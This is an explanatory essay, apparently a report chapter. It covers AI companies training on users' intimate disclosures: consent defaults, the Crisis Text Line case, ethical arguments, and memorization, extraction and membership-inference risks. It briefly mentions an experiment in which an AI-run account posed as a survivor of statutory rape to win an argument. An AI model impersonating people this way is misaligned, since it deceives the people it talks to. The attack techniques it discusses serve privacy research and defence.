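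The fullest comparison of the other large developers is a little older. King and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, read 28 privacy policies, sub-policies and help pages from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as they stood in May 2025. They coded the documents by hand, using categories mainly from California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member reviewed each person's coding. They concluded that all six companies trained on users' chats by default, counting a change that Anthropic announced before they published. All six also appeared to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks.

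Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default, or three years if a human reviewer had read them. Meta kept information for as long as it needed and offered no clear way to opt out of training. Only Microsoft described removing details such as names, phone numbers and sensitive personal data from chats before training on them. The team needed six documents to piece together OpenAI's practices.

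King and colleagues studied what companies reserve the right to do. Where a policy says a company "may" train on chats, they generally assume that it does. They based their finding about Amazon on a notice in its chatbot because its privacy policy didn't mention AI training. Their approach is a reasonable way to study consent, since users who accept a policy accept everything it permits, but it can't show how much chat data ends up in a model. Some details have since changed. OpenAI now says it reduces the personal information in its training data, and Anthropic says it filters or obscures sensitive data. But the finding about defaults still holds. Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, reported in September that most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default.

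### Anthropic's 2025 change

Until 2025 Anthropic, unlike its competitors, trained on consumer chats only if the user had explicitly opted in. It ended this policy on 28 August in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). New users would see the training setting when they signed up. Existing users would see a pop-up, and after 8 October they would have to make a selection to keep using Claude. Anthropic extended retention from 30 days to five years for users who allowed training.

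Anthropic presented this change as "giving users the choice". *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, as did King and colleagues. Both descriptions are partly right. A pop-up that requires an answer comes closer to asking for consent than a setting users must find for themselves. But users already had a choice under the old terms, and the new terms changed what happens if they don't make one. Someone who clicks through the pop-up to get back to a conversation may allow training without having decided to.

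The new terms covered "new or resumed" chats, and Anthropic's help pages say it may use the entire conversation. If a man had told Claude about his childhood abuse in spring 2025, when the default was no training, and resumed the chat that winter with the training setting on, Anthropic could apparently train on the older messages too.

Anthropic said the data would improve its detection of harmful content and Claude's skills in areas like coding, analysis and reasoning. Little of that requires intimate conversations. But the setting covers both chats and coding sessions, so a programmer who is happy to share code has to share everything else too, or use incognito chats for personal matters.

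### Health features

Developers treat some health data separately. On 7 January 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* announced a dedicated space where people could connect medical records and fitness apps. OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models on conversations there. If someone began a health-related conversation elsewhere in ChatGPT, the chatbot would suggest moving to the dedicated space for the extra protection.

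That promise has since narrowed. When the feature launched to US adults on 23 July, OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* ruled out training on the information people connected. Under OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice*, updated on 19 November 2026, the company still doesn't train on the synced records, but depending on the user's settings it may train on conversations that refer to them and on content derived from them. OpenAI says this is to make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant. If a man connects his records and asks what a test result means, OpenAI won't train on the laboratory's report but may train on his question and ChatGPT's explanation.

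Anthropic made a similar commitment in January 2026, when it introduced connections to health records and said, "We do not use users' health data to train models." Its general help page excludes raw content from connected services from training, but not data that someone copies into a conversation. Its *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* allows it to use health data "in an aggregated form" to develop and improve its services. It isn't clear from these terms how Anthropic treats a chat in which Claude summarizes a connected record.

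These protections mostly start when someone connects a record, so the usual training setting applies to the woman who types her husband's diagnosis into an ordinary chat.

### Does leaving the default on count as agreeing?

Silence can be a way of agreeing. If the chair of a meeting asks whether anyone objects to finishing early and nobody speaks, everyone has agreed, because they heard the question, knew how the chair would take their silence and were free to object. A developer can argue that users who leave its training setting on agree in the same way. It discloses the practice in its policy, users can turn the setting off in a few clicks, and anyone who dislikes the terms can use another product.

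Users can easily opt out of training at OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is much less clear that they know they can. King and colleagues cite research showing that most people don't change default settings, particularly when the interface doesn't show what a setting does. Someone who leaves the training setting on may approve of training, may not care, or may not know that the setting exists, and the developer can't tell which. Roughly half of American adults have used an AI tool, according to a Pew study cited in ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026), and probably few of them have read the policies. The closest comparison may be the survey of Twitter users, most of whom didn't know that researchers sometimes used their tweets.

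OpenAI labels the switch that controls training "Improve the model for everyone". King and colleagues object that this label makes refusing feel selfish. The objection seems a little harsh, since better models do help other users, and OpenAI says plainly in the accompanying text that it trains on the content. But the text doesn't mention any risk to the user.

In Europe, the companies don't rely on consent alone. King and colleagues found that every developer whose policies mentioned EU data protection law claimed a "legitimate interest", which is a ground for using personal data without consent. Wheeler quotes Anthropic's version, an interest in ensuring that AI "has a positive impact on society". A company can coherently claim this interest and still offer an opt-out, but the opt-out is then a way to object, and a user who doesn't use it hasn't necessarily agreed to the training.

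Even someone who knowingly leaves the setting on decides before knowing what they will reveal. The woman might sign up to plan meals and mention her husband's illness a year later. A couple who let a photographer wander around their wedding also give open-ended permission, but they can see the photographer and have a fair idea of what the pictures will show. In a chat, the chatbot may not remind the user of the setting when the subject changes. WildChat's users had to accept an agreement about sharing their conversations before they could type anything, and Mireshghallah and colleagues still found a real passport number among their messages.

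Users can change their minds, which partly answers this objection. Anthropic won't use a conversation in future training if the user deletes it. But deletion doesn't remove a conversation from a training run that has already begun, and users don't know when a run will begin. Temporary and incognito chats help only people who foresee that they will say something private. Mireshghallah and colleagues recommend detecting disclosures on the user's device and warning the user before the message is sent. OpenAI originally planned something similar for ChatGPT Health, which would recognize a health conversation and offer to move it somewhere exempt from training. Asking users at the relevant moment therefore seems technically feasible.

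A person writing at 3 a.m. about wanting to die is a harder case. They need a reply, and a question about training data at that point could put them off asking for help. They also can't be expected to look through the settings. A developer could leave conversations like this out of training unless the person agrees later, when they are in a better state to decide.

The opt-out also has an exception that could affect people who describe violence or abuse. Anthropic can still train its safety models on flagged conversations after a user turns training off. It has a good reason for this, because people misusing Claude would otherwise opt out. But in 2025 it gave "less likely to flag harmless conversations" as one benefit of its new terms, which implies that its systems sometimes flag conversations by mistake.

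King and colleagues point out that minors can't legally consent to training. In May 2025, Google trained on the chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opted in, and Microsoft excluded signed-in users under 18. OpenAI and Meta accepted users from 13 and did not mention treating their chats differently, so King and colleagues infer that both probably trained on them by default. (They say the same of Amazon, though one of their tables lists it as not allowing teenagers' accounts.) Anthropic required users to be at least 18 but did not verify this when they signed up. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the company may now ask users to confirm their age. An opt-in for teenagers is better than an opt-out, but when a 14-year-old opts in, no adult has agreed on their behalf.

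Developers reply that they give users controls and de-identify the data, and that real use makes models better. All of this is true to some extent. Anthropic tells users in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* that they "maintain full control", but also warns there that people's rights over training data are limited and that acting on their requests is complex.

The argument that training on users' conversations improves models is strongest for the most sensitive conversations. A model that has never trained on real distress may respond badly to the next person in distress. Chandra and colleagues found that small models matched the advice of mental-health communities more closely after training on posts from those communities. If developers relied on volunteers, models might learn least about people who are ashamed of their problems, because those people may be the least likely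 to volunteer. This is a better reason to ask users for their conversations and explain why they matter than to use them without asking, particularly as developers already manage without most of their business customers' chats.

De-identifying chats protects users but doesn't give them a choice about training. Anthropic separates chats from the user's account details before using them, and says it doesn't use personal data from training to contact people, build profiles of them or sell them anything. That rules out several of the uses people would most resent. But the user's story remains in the chat, and King and colleagues warn that a chat stripped of names can still contain enough to identify someone. If a developer could rule out identification completely, it might argue that the user had nothing left to consent to.

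## What could be wrong with using a disclosure if no one is ever identified?

Suppose a developer could guarantee that no model would repeat the woman's post and that nobody, even with later techniques, would ever connect it with her or her husband. Real safeguards fall short of this, but the assumption lets us consider other objections separately from the fear of exposure. If exposure is all that matters, a developer who anonymizes the post perfectly owes her nothing more.

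The closest real case is a 2022 dispute about the helpline Crisis Text Line. The helpline insisted that the data it had shared was anonymous, but critics still objected.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai

Crisis Text Line is a US nonprofit whose trained volunteers have answered text messages from people in crisis since 2013. *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”*, by former volunteer Reierson (2024), quotes a 2016 web page where the nonprofit told researchers "no commercial use. Never ever ever." The nonprofit had removed this language by the end of July 2017. A for-profit company, Loris.ai, was created that November and received a licence in January 2018 to use de-identified transcripts of crisis conversations. The same person ran both organizations, and Crisis Text Line kept a significant share in the company.

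Loris.ai was originally meant to train workers to handle difficult conversations, but it came to sell customer service software. According to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*, the company advertised that its AI drew on an analysis of nearly 200 million messages. Politico reported the data-sharing arrangement on 28 January 2022.

Crisis Text Line defended itself in *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters*. It said that it had removed names, addresses, phone numbers and much else from the transcripts, that Loris.ai could see them only in an environment the helpline controlled, and that the aim was to make customer support more empathetic. It also said that every texter had consented to its terms, which it sent as an automatic reply to the first message. The fullest defence came from a founding board member, danah boyd (2022), in *Crisis Text Line,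 from my perspective*. Some of the board had hoped that Loris.ai would pay for the crisis work, while boyd was drawn to the idea that more people might learn the counsellors' skills, so that fewer would need a crisis line.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, had earlier praised the helpline's handling of data, but EPIC (2022) condemned the commercial use "regardless of how the data is processed and scrubbed". Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, doubted that people in a crisis had given fully informed consent.

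Crisis Text Line ended the data sharing on 31 January. It said in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* that it had asked Loris.ai to delete the data, which the company had not accessed since the beginning of 2020. It also added a plain summary to its terms. In hindsight, boyd would have voted against the arrangement. Trujillo (2025), the helpline's later chief executive, wrote in *Response From Crisis Text Line to “Commentary on ‘Protecting User Privacy’”* that the helpline had cut all ties with Loris.ai in 2022 and had never gained financially from sharing the data.

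The helpline also used transcripts to train its counsellors and to decide which incoming messages were most urgent, and it shared scrubbed transcripts with academics. Texters hadn't explicitly agreed to any of this either, yet these uses angered people much less, and EPIC had supported the academic work. A good account of what was wrong with Loris.ai should explain why it seemed so much worse than the helpline's other uses.

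### Using a person merely as a means

Immanuel Kant's formula of humanity requires us to treat people always as ends and never merely as means. It still allows us to use people, as passengers use bus drivers. The argument against training is that a developer who trains on the woman's post uses her for its own purposes without her consent. If using a person without her consent is using her merely as a means, the developer wrongs her even if she never finds out and loses nothing.

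The developer may not be using *her*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* describes a runner who enjoys a passing stranger's singing and so benefits from the stranger without using him. On one account, using someone means intentionally doing something to or with them, and intending their presence or participation to help achieve one's goal. It is an open question whether using information derived from a person, such as their social media activity, counts as using the person. The developer's intention seems important. A team that picks r/SuicideWatch because people write there in crisis intends their distress to contribute to its model. A company that collects the same post while copying much of the web is more like the runner.

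The claim about consent has clearer counterexamples. If a woman stands in a man's shadow to keep the sun out of her eyes, she uses him without his consent, but hardly anyone would say she wrongs him. In another example, young hikers lost in the Rocky Mountains secretly follow a man who knows the way down. He has no choice about helping them, but he loses nothing. Training on a perfectly anonymous post looks a lot like following that man.

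Some philosophers reply that the hikers do nothing wrong because the man has no right to decide whether they benefit from his knowledge of the route. The woman may have a right to decide what others do with her confidences, but then her objection depends on that right, which needs a defence beyond Kant's formula.

People can also wrong each other without doing harm. The encyclopedia describes a salesman who threatens to tell the office that a colleague is a lesbian unless she gives him sales leads. She takes the threat for a joke, because everyone already knows, and gives him the leads, which he was entitled to anyway. He arguably wrongs her although she loses nothing. However, he was trying to coerce her, and a researcher who copies an anonymous post isn't trying to do anything comparable.

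Consent also doesn't explain why Loris.ai was worse than sorting messages by urgency, since texters had accepted the same terms for both. Whether texters could share the purpose explains it better. Someone who has been suicidal can easily want the next person in crisis to get a faster reply, but has no particular reason to want smoother complaints calls. Kant suggests that we use people merely as means when they can't share our end, but philosophers who try to make this precise often end up with a narrower test. On one version, people can't share an end if pursuing it would defeat a goal they refuse to give up. Loris.ai would mostly pass that test, because politer customer service defeats very few people's goals. The looser idea, that it matters whether disclosers would endorse the purpose, fits the reaction to Loris.ai better. It gives developers a reason to prefer some uses to others, but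 it doesn't ban using disclosures.

### Exploitation and who gains

Exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of them by using their vulnerability for one's own benefit, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001). The word also has a neutral sense, which *Exploitation, Solidarity, and Dignity* describes as extracting benefits from some source. AI companies clearly exploit forum text in the neutral sense, so the question is whether they also take unfair advantage of the people who wrote it.

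The woman was vulnerable. She posted because she was exhausted and had promised not to talk to her husband's family. Others benefit from posts like hers. Reddit earns licence fees, developers get better products, and academics get publications. Using her post could be exploitative even if perfect anonymity leaves her no worse off than if they had all ignored her, because exploitation doesn't require a loss. A seller who demands $1,000 for water from a hiker dying of thirst may save the hiker's life and still take unfair advantage.

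Perhaps the use is unfair because nobody pays her. Alan Wertheimer proposed that a fair price is what something would fetch in a competitive market without undue pressure or unequal information. One forum post would probably fetch close to nothing, since *LLUMI* used so many that losing one would hardly have mattered. A few cents would not satisfy anyone who felt exploited. A forum's members have a stronger claim together, because losing all of their posts would certainly matter to a developer.

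Other philosophers think that exploitation is a failure of respect. Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder argue that when we meet people whose basic needs are unmet, we should respond to those needs, whereas an exploiter sees them as a chance to profit. Wood (1995) argues in *Exploitation* that we exploit people when we use them by taking advantage of a vulnerability, and that we find it shameful to do this and degrading to have it done to us.

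These accounts explain quite well how Loris.ai differs from the helpline's other uses of messages. Sorting messages by risk is a response to the distress that produced them, while using them for customer-service software exploits that distress for someone else's benefit. By the same reasoning, a company doesn't exploit people merely by making money from a chatbot that answers them well when they are in distress, but it would if it used the same conversations to learn how to keep lonely people subscribed.

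Asking for consent during a crisis is a separate problem. John Locke thought that a merchant could fairly sell an anchor at the market price, but not at fifty times that price to the captain of a ship in distress. Crisis Text Line presented its terms when people most needed a reply. Anyone who would have refused those terms on an ordinary day was in a position somewhat like the captain's, although an anonymous texter gives up much less.

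The helpline may have exploited people even though it made no financial gain. Taking unfair advantage of someone is exploitation even if the exploiter ends up worse off overall, although it is less clear that merely intending to benefit is enough. In any case, Loris.ai got a product out of the data.

Finally, Hillel Steiner argues that exploitation occurs when one side gains more, and the other less, than they would have without a previous injustice. Trujillo reports that, in the helpline's optional survey, about two-thirds of texters had no access to professional mental health support. If a society wrongly denies people care and they turn to forums and chatbots instead, companies that profit from what they write there may be exploiting them in Steiner's sense. Those companies would then have a reason to return some of the benefit, perhaps by offering the resulting tool free to the people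 whose writing trained it.

### Confidences as a commodity

People in support forums answer each other without pay. The man whose uncle abused him gets replies from other survivors, and he may later reply to someone else. Critics who object to commodification claim that people share these confidences as part of mutual aid, and that turning them into a product without consent treats people's trust as raw material. EPIC made roughly this complaint about Crisis Text Line, on behalf of both the texters and the volunteers who answered them.

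The transcripts also contain the volunteers' words, so people who thought they were donating their time to strangers in crisis were also writing material for a commercial product. Reierson doubts that they ever gave informed consent to research, though the helpline maintains that they accepted a policy covering it. The founder once described the helpline as a "new gig economy for volunteerism", according to Vice's *Crisis Text Line and the Silicon Valleyfication of Everything*.

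Money alone can't be what makes this wrong. Therapists charge for listening, and few people object when a charity shop sells donated coats. Loris.ai was supposed to work a little like a charity shop, because the helpline's share in it would pay for crisis counselling. But most texters had no idea they were donating anything, while people who donate coats know the shop will sell them.

The helpline had also publicly ruled out commercial use. Breaking that promise would have been serious even if selling transcripts were otherwise fine, so this part of the case doesn't apply to forums that never made one. The rest applies fairly well when a platform sells its members' posts, but much less well when researchers build a free tool for the forum.

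### Control over one's own story

A person can mind what happens to her story even if nobody knows it is hers. Suppose a novelist uses a friend's divorce and changes every name. No reader recognizes the friend, but she is still angry because she wanted to decide whether and how to tell the story. Contextual integrity supports a similar complaint about training, since a disclosure still reaches new recipients and serves a new purpose after the name is removed.

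However, unlike the novelist who retells the divorce, a model under perfect anonymity never retells the woman's post. It might learn from thousands of posts like hers that people who care for a sick relative are often exhausted. It's hard to say she has lost control of a story that nobody hears. Most of the people Reagle interviewed seem to have thought similarly, because they worried more about someone linking a post to them than about copies existing.

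The complaint is much stronger when a model writes as if it had lived through such things itself. In the Zurich experiment, an AI-run account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape to win an argument. If a developer trained a model on survivors' posts so that it could do this convincingly, the survivors could fairly object that their experience had been used to fabricate testimony. Keeping them anonymous would not answer that objection, and real survivors might find it harder to be believed.

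### Harm to a group

Anonymity protects the people who wrote the disclosures. It doesn't protect others who share their diagnosis, including those who never posted anything.

People often post in schizophrenia forums when something has gone wrong. A model trained on their posts might therefore learn to associate the diagnosis with crisis and confusion, and respond condescendingly to a user who mentions it while asking for help with a job application. *Mental Health Equity in LLMs* (2025) tested language models for bias about mental health using anonymized Reddit posts from a collection that developers had already used to train models such as MentaLLaMA. It found that techniques for reducing harmful outputs showed some promise, so leaving disclosures out may not be the only remedy. Leaving them out could even make stereotypes worse, because the model would learn about schizophrenia mainly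 from people who don't have it. A dataset's builders can and should test whether it increases or reduces prejudice before releasing a model.

A second danger is that people stop asking for help. In WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line’s Data Sharing*, Keith Porcaro asked readers whether they would keep texting the helpline if it told them it would use the conversation to build a customer-support tool. Those who stopped would lose the help. In a forum, other members would also lose the replies those people might have written.

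This is plausible, but the case provides little evidence for it. Crisis Text Line had handled over 6.7 million conversations when the story broke, according to the BBC, and nearly 10 million by January 2025, according to Trujillo. That is a faster average pace than in its first eight years or so. People evidently kept using the service, though many people in crisis may never have heard of the scandal, and the totals don't count those who stayed away. Members of a forum talk to each other, so they would be more likely to find out, as members of r/schizophrenia did.

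A developer could avoid this harm by keeping its use of the posts secret. But then it would be relying on people not knowing something that would change their behaviour, which is a good reason to think it should have asked them.

### The case for using disclosures

The argument for training on real disclosures starts from how many people in distress already talk to chatbots. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how often this happened and described an update to GPT-5, the model ChatGPT then used. Clinicians compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o, and an automated test compared it with the previous version of GPT-5.

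| Signs in the conversation | Share of users in a given week | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, according to clinicians | Automated score before and after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

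OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to count. Its scores don't describe ordinary use, because it chose difficult test cases. Even if ChatGPT's only users were the 230 million people who ask it about health each week, 0.15 percent of them would be 345,000 people.

People in distress who turn to a model will get some answer whatever anyone decides about training data. If refusing to train on real disclosures of distress makes that answer worse, the refusal harms someone in danger to protect people who face no danger when anonymity is perfect. A defender of strict consent has to accept that harm or show that developers can do as well without the disclosures.

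In the debate over Crisis Text Line, boyd stated this view unusually directly. Early on, boyd decided that it was ethical to use conversations to train counsellors without texters' explicit consent, and unethical not to, because the next texter would get worse help. Crisis Text Line said that data from over 200 million messages informed a system that was 86 percent effective at identifying texters at imminent risk, who then reached a counsellor sooner. It didn't say how often the system raised false alarms, and boyd worried that the signals could be biased. Still, faster help is a serious benefit to people in the same situation as those who supplied the data. It is less clear that boyd's argument extends to chatbots, and boyd refused when the board discussed automating some of the conversations themselves.

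Developers may not need real disclosures, since OpenAI's update suggests that they can get quite far with expert help. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal answers to mental-health prompts, rated models' answers or advised on the approach. OpenAI mentions data from real conversations as a way to find and measure problems, but doesn't say whether it trained on any, so we can't tell from its results how much of the improvement came from the clinicians' work.

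What clinicians can supply is also limited. Those who rated the answers agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so professional training doesn't settle what a good reply is. People who have been through a crisis may know things about it that clinicians don't. Invented messages may also be too tidy. Someone asked to write a prompt about caring for a husband with multiple sclerosis might leave out the broken promise and the exhaustion that make the woman's question difficult. In a later update, OpenAI noted that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across many messages or buried in ordinary conversation. A model trained only on short, explicit examples may miss them.

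Excluding real disclosures would probably harm some groups more than others. People whose language and circumstances are common in published text may still get decent answers. *Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic* (2026) evaluated mental health advice in Bangla using real cases from Bangladesh, because family pressures and sources of help differ from place to place. The cases came from public Facebook groups, a television programme and questionnaires that university students filled in voluntarily.

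This is a good argument for collecting material from neglected groups, but not for scraping whatever is available. *MindSET* (2025), which describes a large collection of mental-health posts from Reddit, warns that the site's users are disproportionately male and English-speaking, so adding more Reddit posts would do little for a Bangladeshi grandmother. The Bangla project also shows that researchers can ask for consent. Its students gave informed consent, and the team acknowledged that people who had posted publicly on Facebook had not thereby consented.

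Many disclosers would probably be glad to help. People in support forums already spend hours answering strangers, and some would welcome the chance for their own hardship to help someone else. Forbidding all training on disclosures would ignore their wishes too. Reusing conversations to help others is a way of paying it forward, according to boyd, who admits that texters may not contact the helpline for that reason. The possibility that many people would agree to this use is mainly a reason to ask them.

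A teaching case from the University of Groningen's *Researcher* illustrates how asking late can set a project back. A researcher has spent two years building a speech tool for people with speech disorders, using public YouTube videos, and then realizes that several creators never imagined this use. Deleting their videos would add another two years and lose the project its funding. The commentary behind the case recommends working with the community from the start, which would have prevented the dilemma because people who help choose a project's purpose can also say which uses of their material they would refuse.

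### Words, votes and rankings

A preference dataset can contain a person's disclosure, strangers' votes on the replies to it, and an annotator's ranking of new answers. The people who supplied these have different grounds for complaint.

All of the objections above apply to the woman's words because they contain what she confided. What the model learns to do with those words also matters. When researchers use her post as a prompt, the model learns to answer people like her. But in OpenAI's summarization project, the models learned to reproduce posters' own summaries of their troubles. Teaching a model to write as a discloser comes closer to taking over her story than teaching it to reply to her, and it needs a better justification.

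The strangers who upvoted "call his sister" have little to complain about if a developer counts their votes, since they revealed almost nothing about themselves and took only a second to vote. The woman has more reason to complain, because the votes are useless without her post and because the developer lets the voters decide what counts as helping her. The stranger who told her that it was her husband's decision could also object, since the dataset labels that reply the worse answer, when it may have been the better one.

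An annotator who ranks three new answers knows what the ranking is for, has agreed to provide it and is paid. The same is true of a clinician who writes an ideal reply. Low pay or distressing material can still make the work exploitative, but the work doesn't use anything the annotator told someone in confidence. If the developer's staff invented the prompt, there may be no discloser who could be wronged. If the prompt is the woman's real post, the annotator's consent covers only the ranking, and the developer still has to justify using the post.

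## Can training expose what people disclosed?

No developer can yet guarantee that a model will never repeat the woman's post. Language models sometimes retain pieces of their training text, and the systems that hold the text during training can also leak it. How much a model retains depends heavily on the training method, but most experiments comparing methods have used computer code or mathematics problems, so applying their results to personal disclosures takes some care.

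### What a model can give away

A model has memorized a text verbatim if it can reproduce it word for word. Researchers usually test for this by giving the model the start of a training example and checking whether it continues with the rest. Extraction means getting training text out of the model. In membership inference, someone who already has a text uses the model's behaviour to work out whether the text was in its training data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of attacks, describes a continuum between extraction and membership inference, since reproducing a text usually also reveals that the model was trained on it.

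Extraction would harm the woman most directly. If someone typed a sentence like her first one and the model continued with the medication and the promise, a stranger would learn a couple's secret without knowing who they were, but her husband's sister might recognize them. Extraction adds little risk while the post is still online, because the post is easier to find with a search engine. It matters much more for posts that people have deleted and for chats that nobody outside the company was supposed to see.

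Membership inference requires the attacker to already have the text, but it can still reveal where else that text has appeared. Suppose the uncle of the man who posted in the survivors' forum finds an unsigned page on a family computer that describes the abuse. It might be a diary entry that nobody else has read. If the uncle can show that a model built from the forum was trained on those words, he learns that his nephew has told other people.

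The same technique could help people find out whether a company trained on their disclosures, which they currently can't do. It would be useful as evidence only if it rarely flagged texts that the company had never used.

### Which texts are most at risk

*Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) identifies rare, unique and duplicated texts as likely to be memorized. Rarity matters because a model can predict ordinary sentences without retaining any particular example. From thousands of posts about caring for a sick husband, it can learn that "I'm exhausted" is a likely thing to say. But disclosures are also full of details specific to one person, such as that a husband learned he was sick in March and then stopped taking his medication. The model can't learn those details from other people's posts, so it can predict them well only by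 retaining them.

Each extra copy of a text in the training data makes the model more likely to memorize it. Forum posts get copied more often than their writers may realize. Bots and archives keep duplicates, and a preference dataset repeats the woman's post with every pair of replies to it.

Repetition only partly predicts what a model memorizes. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues fine-tuned models on 26,306 discharge summaries from a Munich hospital (*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, 2026). How often a name appeared in the summaries explained less than 24 percent of the variation in how often one model reproduced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet models memorized them only when the team made each training step about ten times larger. The team suspects that the text around a name and the name's usefulness for the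 task matter more than its frequency.

Long texts are at greater risk partly because they give a model more to continue from. Szep and colleagues recovered names much more often when they supplied 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of preceding text instead of 25, though supplying more than 50 helped little. Length also makes it easier to detect whether a text was in the training data. Suppose training makes each word of a post 2 percent more probable, on average. A 20-word post becomes about 1.5 times as probable, which is hard to tell from chance, while a 400-word post becomes about 2,750 times as probable.

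### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose a model was trained on texts from a survivors' forum, and an attacker has 100,000 texts, 1,000 of which were in the training data. The attacker can choose between two methods of membership inference.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Members it flags (true-positive rate) | 80% | 10% |
| Non-members it flags by mistake (false-positive rate) | 20% | 0.01% |
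| Average accuracy across the two groups | 80% | 55% |
| Members flagged | 800 | 100 |
| Non-members flagged | 19,800 | about 10 |
| Chance that a flagged text is a member | 4% | 91% |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule. If π is the share of texts that are members (here 0.01), TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate, then

$$P(\text{member}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

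Method A is far more accurate on average, but almost all of its flags are false alarms, so a person it flags can plausibly deny having posted. Method B is barely better than chance on average, but it exposes about 100 people with near certainty. An average can therefore make a model look safe when it is dangerous for a minority of the people in its data. False alarms also matter to someone who wants to prove that a company used her post, because a method that flags a fifth of unused texts can't prove that hers was used.

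### Fine-tuning

It is hard to detect that a model was trained on a text if the text appeared only in its pretraining data. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which most membership attacks on pretraining data barely beat guessing, partly because developers train on so much text and go through it only about once. Fine-tuning datasets are far smaller, and developers go through them more times. Szep and colleagues made between 10 and 25 passes.

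Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) at Google made an early comparison of the alignment stages in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*. They had a large model write 6,554 Python examples so that they could control exactly which models trained on them. They put invented file paths that looked like personal data into some of the examples, such as a research folder belonging to a "MeganCollins". They then trained models on the examples in different ways and tested what the finished models could reproduce.

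An example counted as memorized if it passed two tests. First, the model, given the beginning of the example, had to produce a continuation within a normalized edit distance of 0.1 from the original, which allows at most 20 single-character changes in a 200-character passage. Second, a control model that had never trained on the examples had to fail at the same task. Without the control, code that a model could predict from the beginning alone would count as memorized.

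| How the team used the examples | Whole examples memorized | File paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Training a reward model, followed by reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
| Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO | 18.2% to 19.5% | 0.6% |

Direct fine-tuning did badly on both measures, as expected, since it trains the model to produce the examples word by word. Each invented path appeared in about 15 examples, so the 50 percent figure applies to repeated details, not to something a person mentioned once.

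The hospital study is closer to the risk that disclosers face. Szep and colleagues trained models to write a patient's follow-up plan from the rest of the discharge summary. Names appeared only in the text that the models read, not in the plans they had to write. The woman's post is also text that a model only reads when a developer fine-tunes it on the reply. Fine-tuning still made the model the team examined more confident about the names. When the team supplied the preceding text and a name's first letter, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave the right name 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times afterwards, though both totals covered only 15 different names.

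The effect was inconsistent in larger models. The count for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 83 to 48. The models had presumably not been trained on these private records before fine-tuning, so their early correct answers were probably guesses based on common names or clues in the text. The later totals must include some lucky guesses too. The study is good evidence that models can retain names from their training text, but weaker evidence of how often they do.

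Both studies count only exact or nearly exact copies, so they may miss much of the training data a model reproduces. For *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) generated a million samples from OLMo 2, whose fine-tuning data is public. They compared the samples with the model's 939,000 fine-tuning examples by similarity of meaning. They estimated that matching by wording would have undercounted the extracted data at least tenfold. In one case, the model reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic question with the same correct answer but different wrong options. The model seemed more likely to reproduce examples that appeared in several versions or resembled text from earlier training.

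The team mainly wanted to know whether a competitor could copy a developer's training data this way. It largely could, since a second model trained on the extracted text came close to the original on most benchmarks. For disclosers, matching by meaning is in one way the better measure, because the husband's family might still recognize the story if a model changed "March" to "April" and "sister" to "brother". But matching by meaning could also exaggerate the danger. Many people write about hiding a diagnosis, so a model that has learned how such stories usually go might write one very like the woman's without having retained hers.

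### Reward models and reinforcement learning

A language model memorizes far less of a text when the text is used to train a reward model instead of the language model itself. In the Google experiment, memorization of whole examples fell from 17.6 percent to 0.9 percent, and the final model reproduced none of the planted file paths. The language model learns only from the reward model's scores, which can carry very little of what someone disclosed.

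That protects people from users of the final language model, but not necessarily from someone who has access to the reward model. Pappu and colleagues found that reward models trained on their examples gave preferred and rejected file paths clearly different scores, while a reward model that hadn't trained on them scored both about the same. Someone with access to a reward model might therefore be able to tell what it trained on, which is a reason for caution about publishing one trained on disclosures.

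During reinforcement learning itself, the language model sees only the prompts. The woman's post would be a prompt here, so it matters to her whether models memorize prompts. Pappu and colleagues found that their model memorized fewer than 0.5 percent of prompts, even after 70 passes through the data. It memorized more when they weakened the penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model.

A weak penalty also had the benefit of letting the model lose some of what it had memorized in fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model reproduced the planted file paths in 54.8 percent of its completions. Reinforcement learning with the weakest penalty reduced this to 12.6 percent, while the strongest penalty left it unchanged. But at every setting, the model retained between 43 and 47 percent of the 319 whole examples it had memorized. The team overstates this result in its abstract, writing that memorized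 examples survive "in the majority of cases", when fewer than half did. Even so, a developer who fine-tunes on disclosures can't count on later training to remove them.

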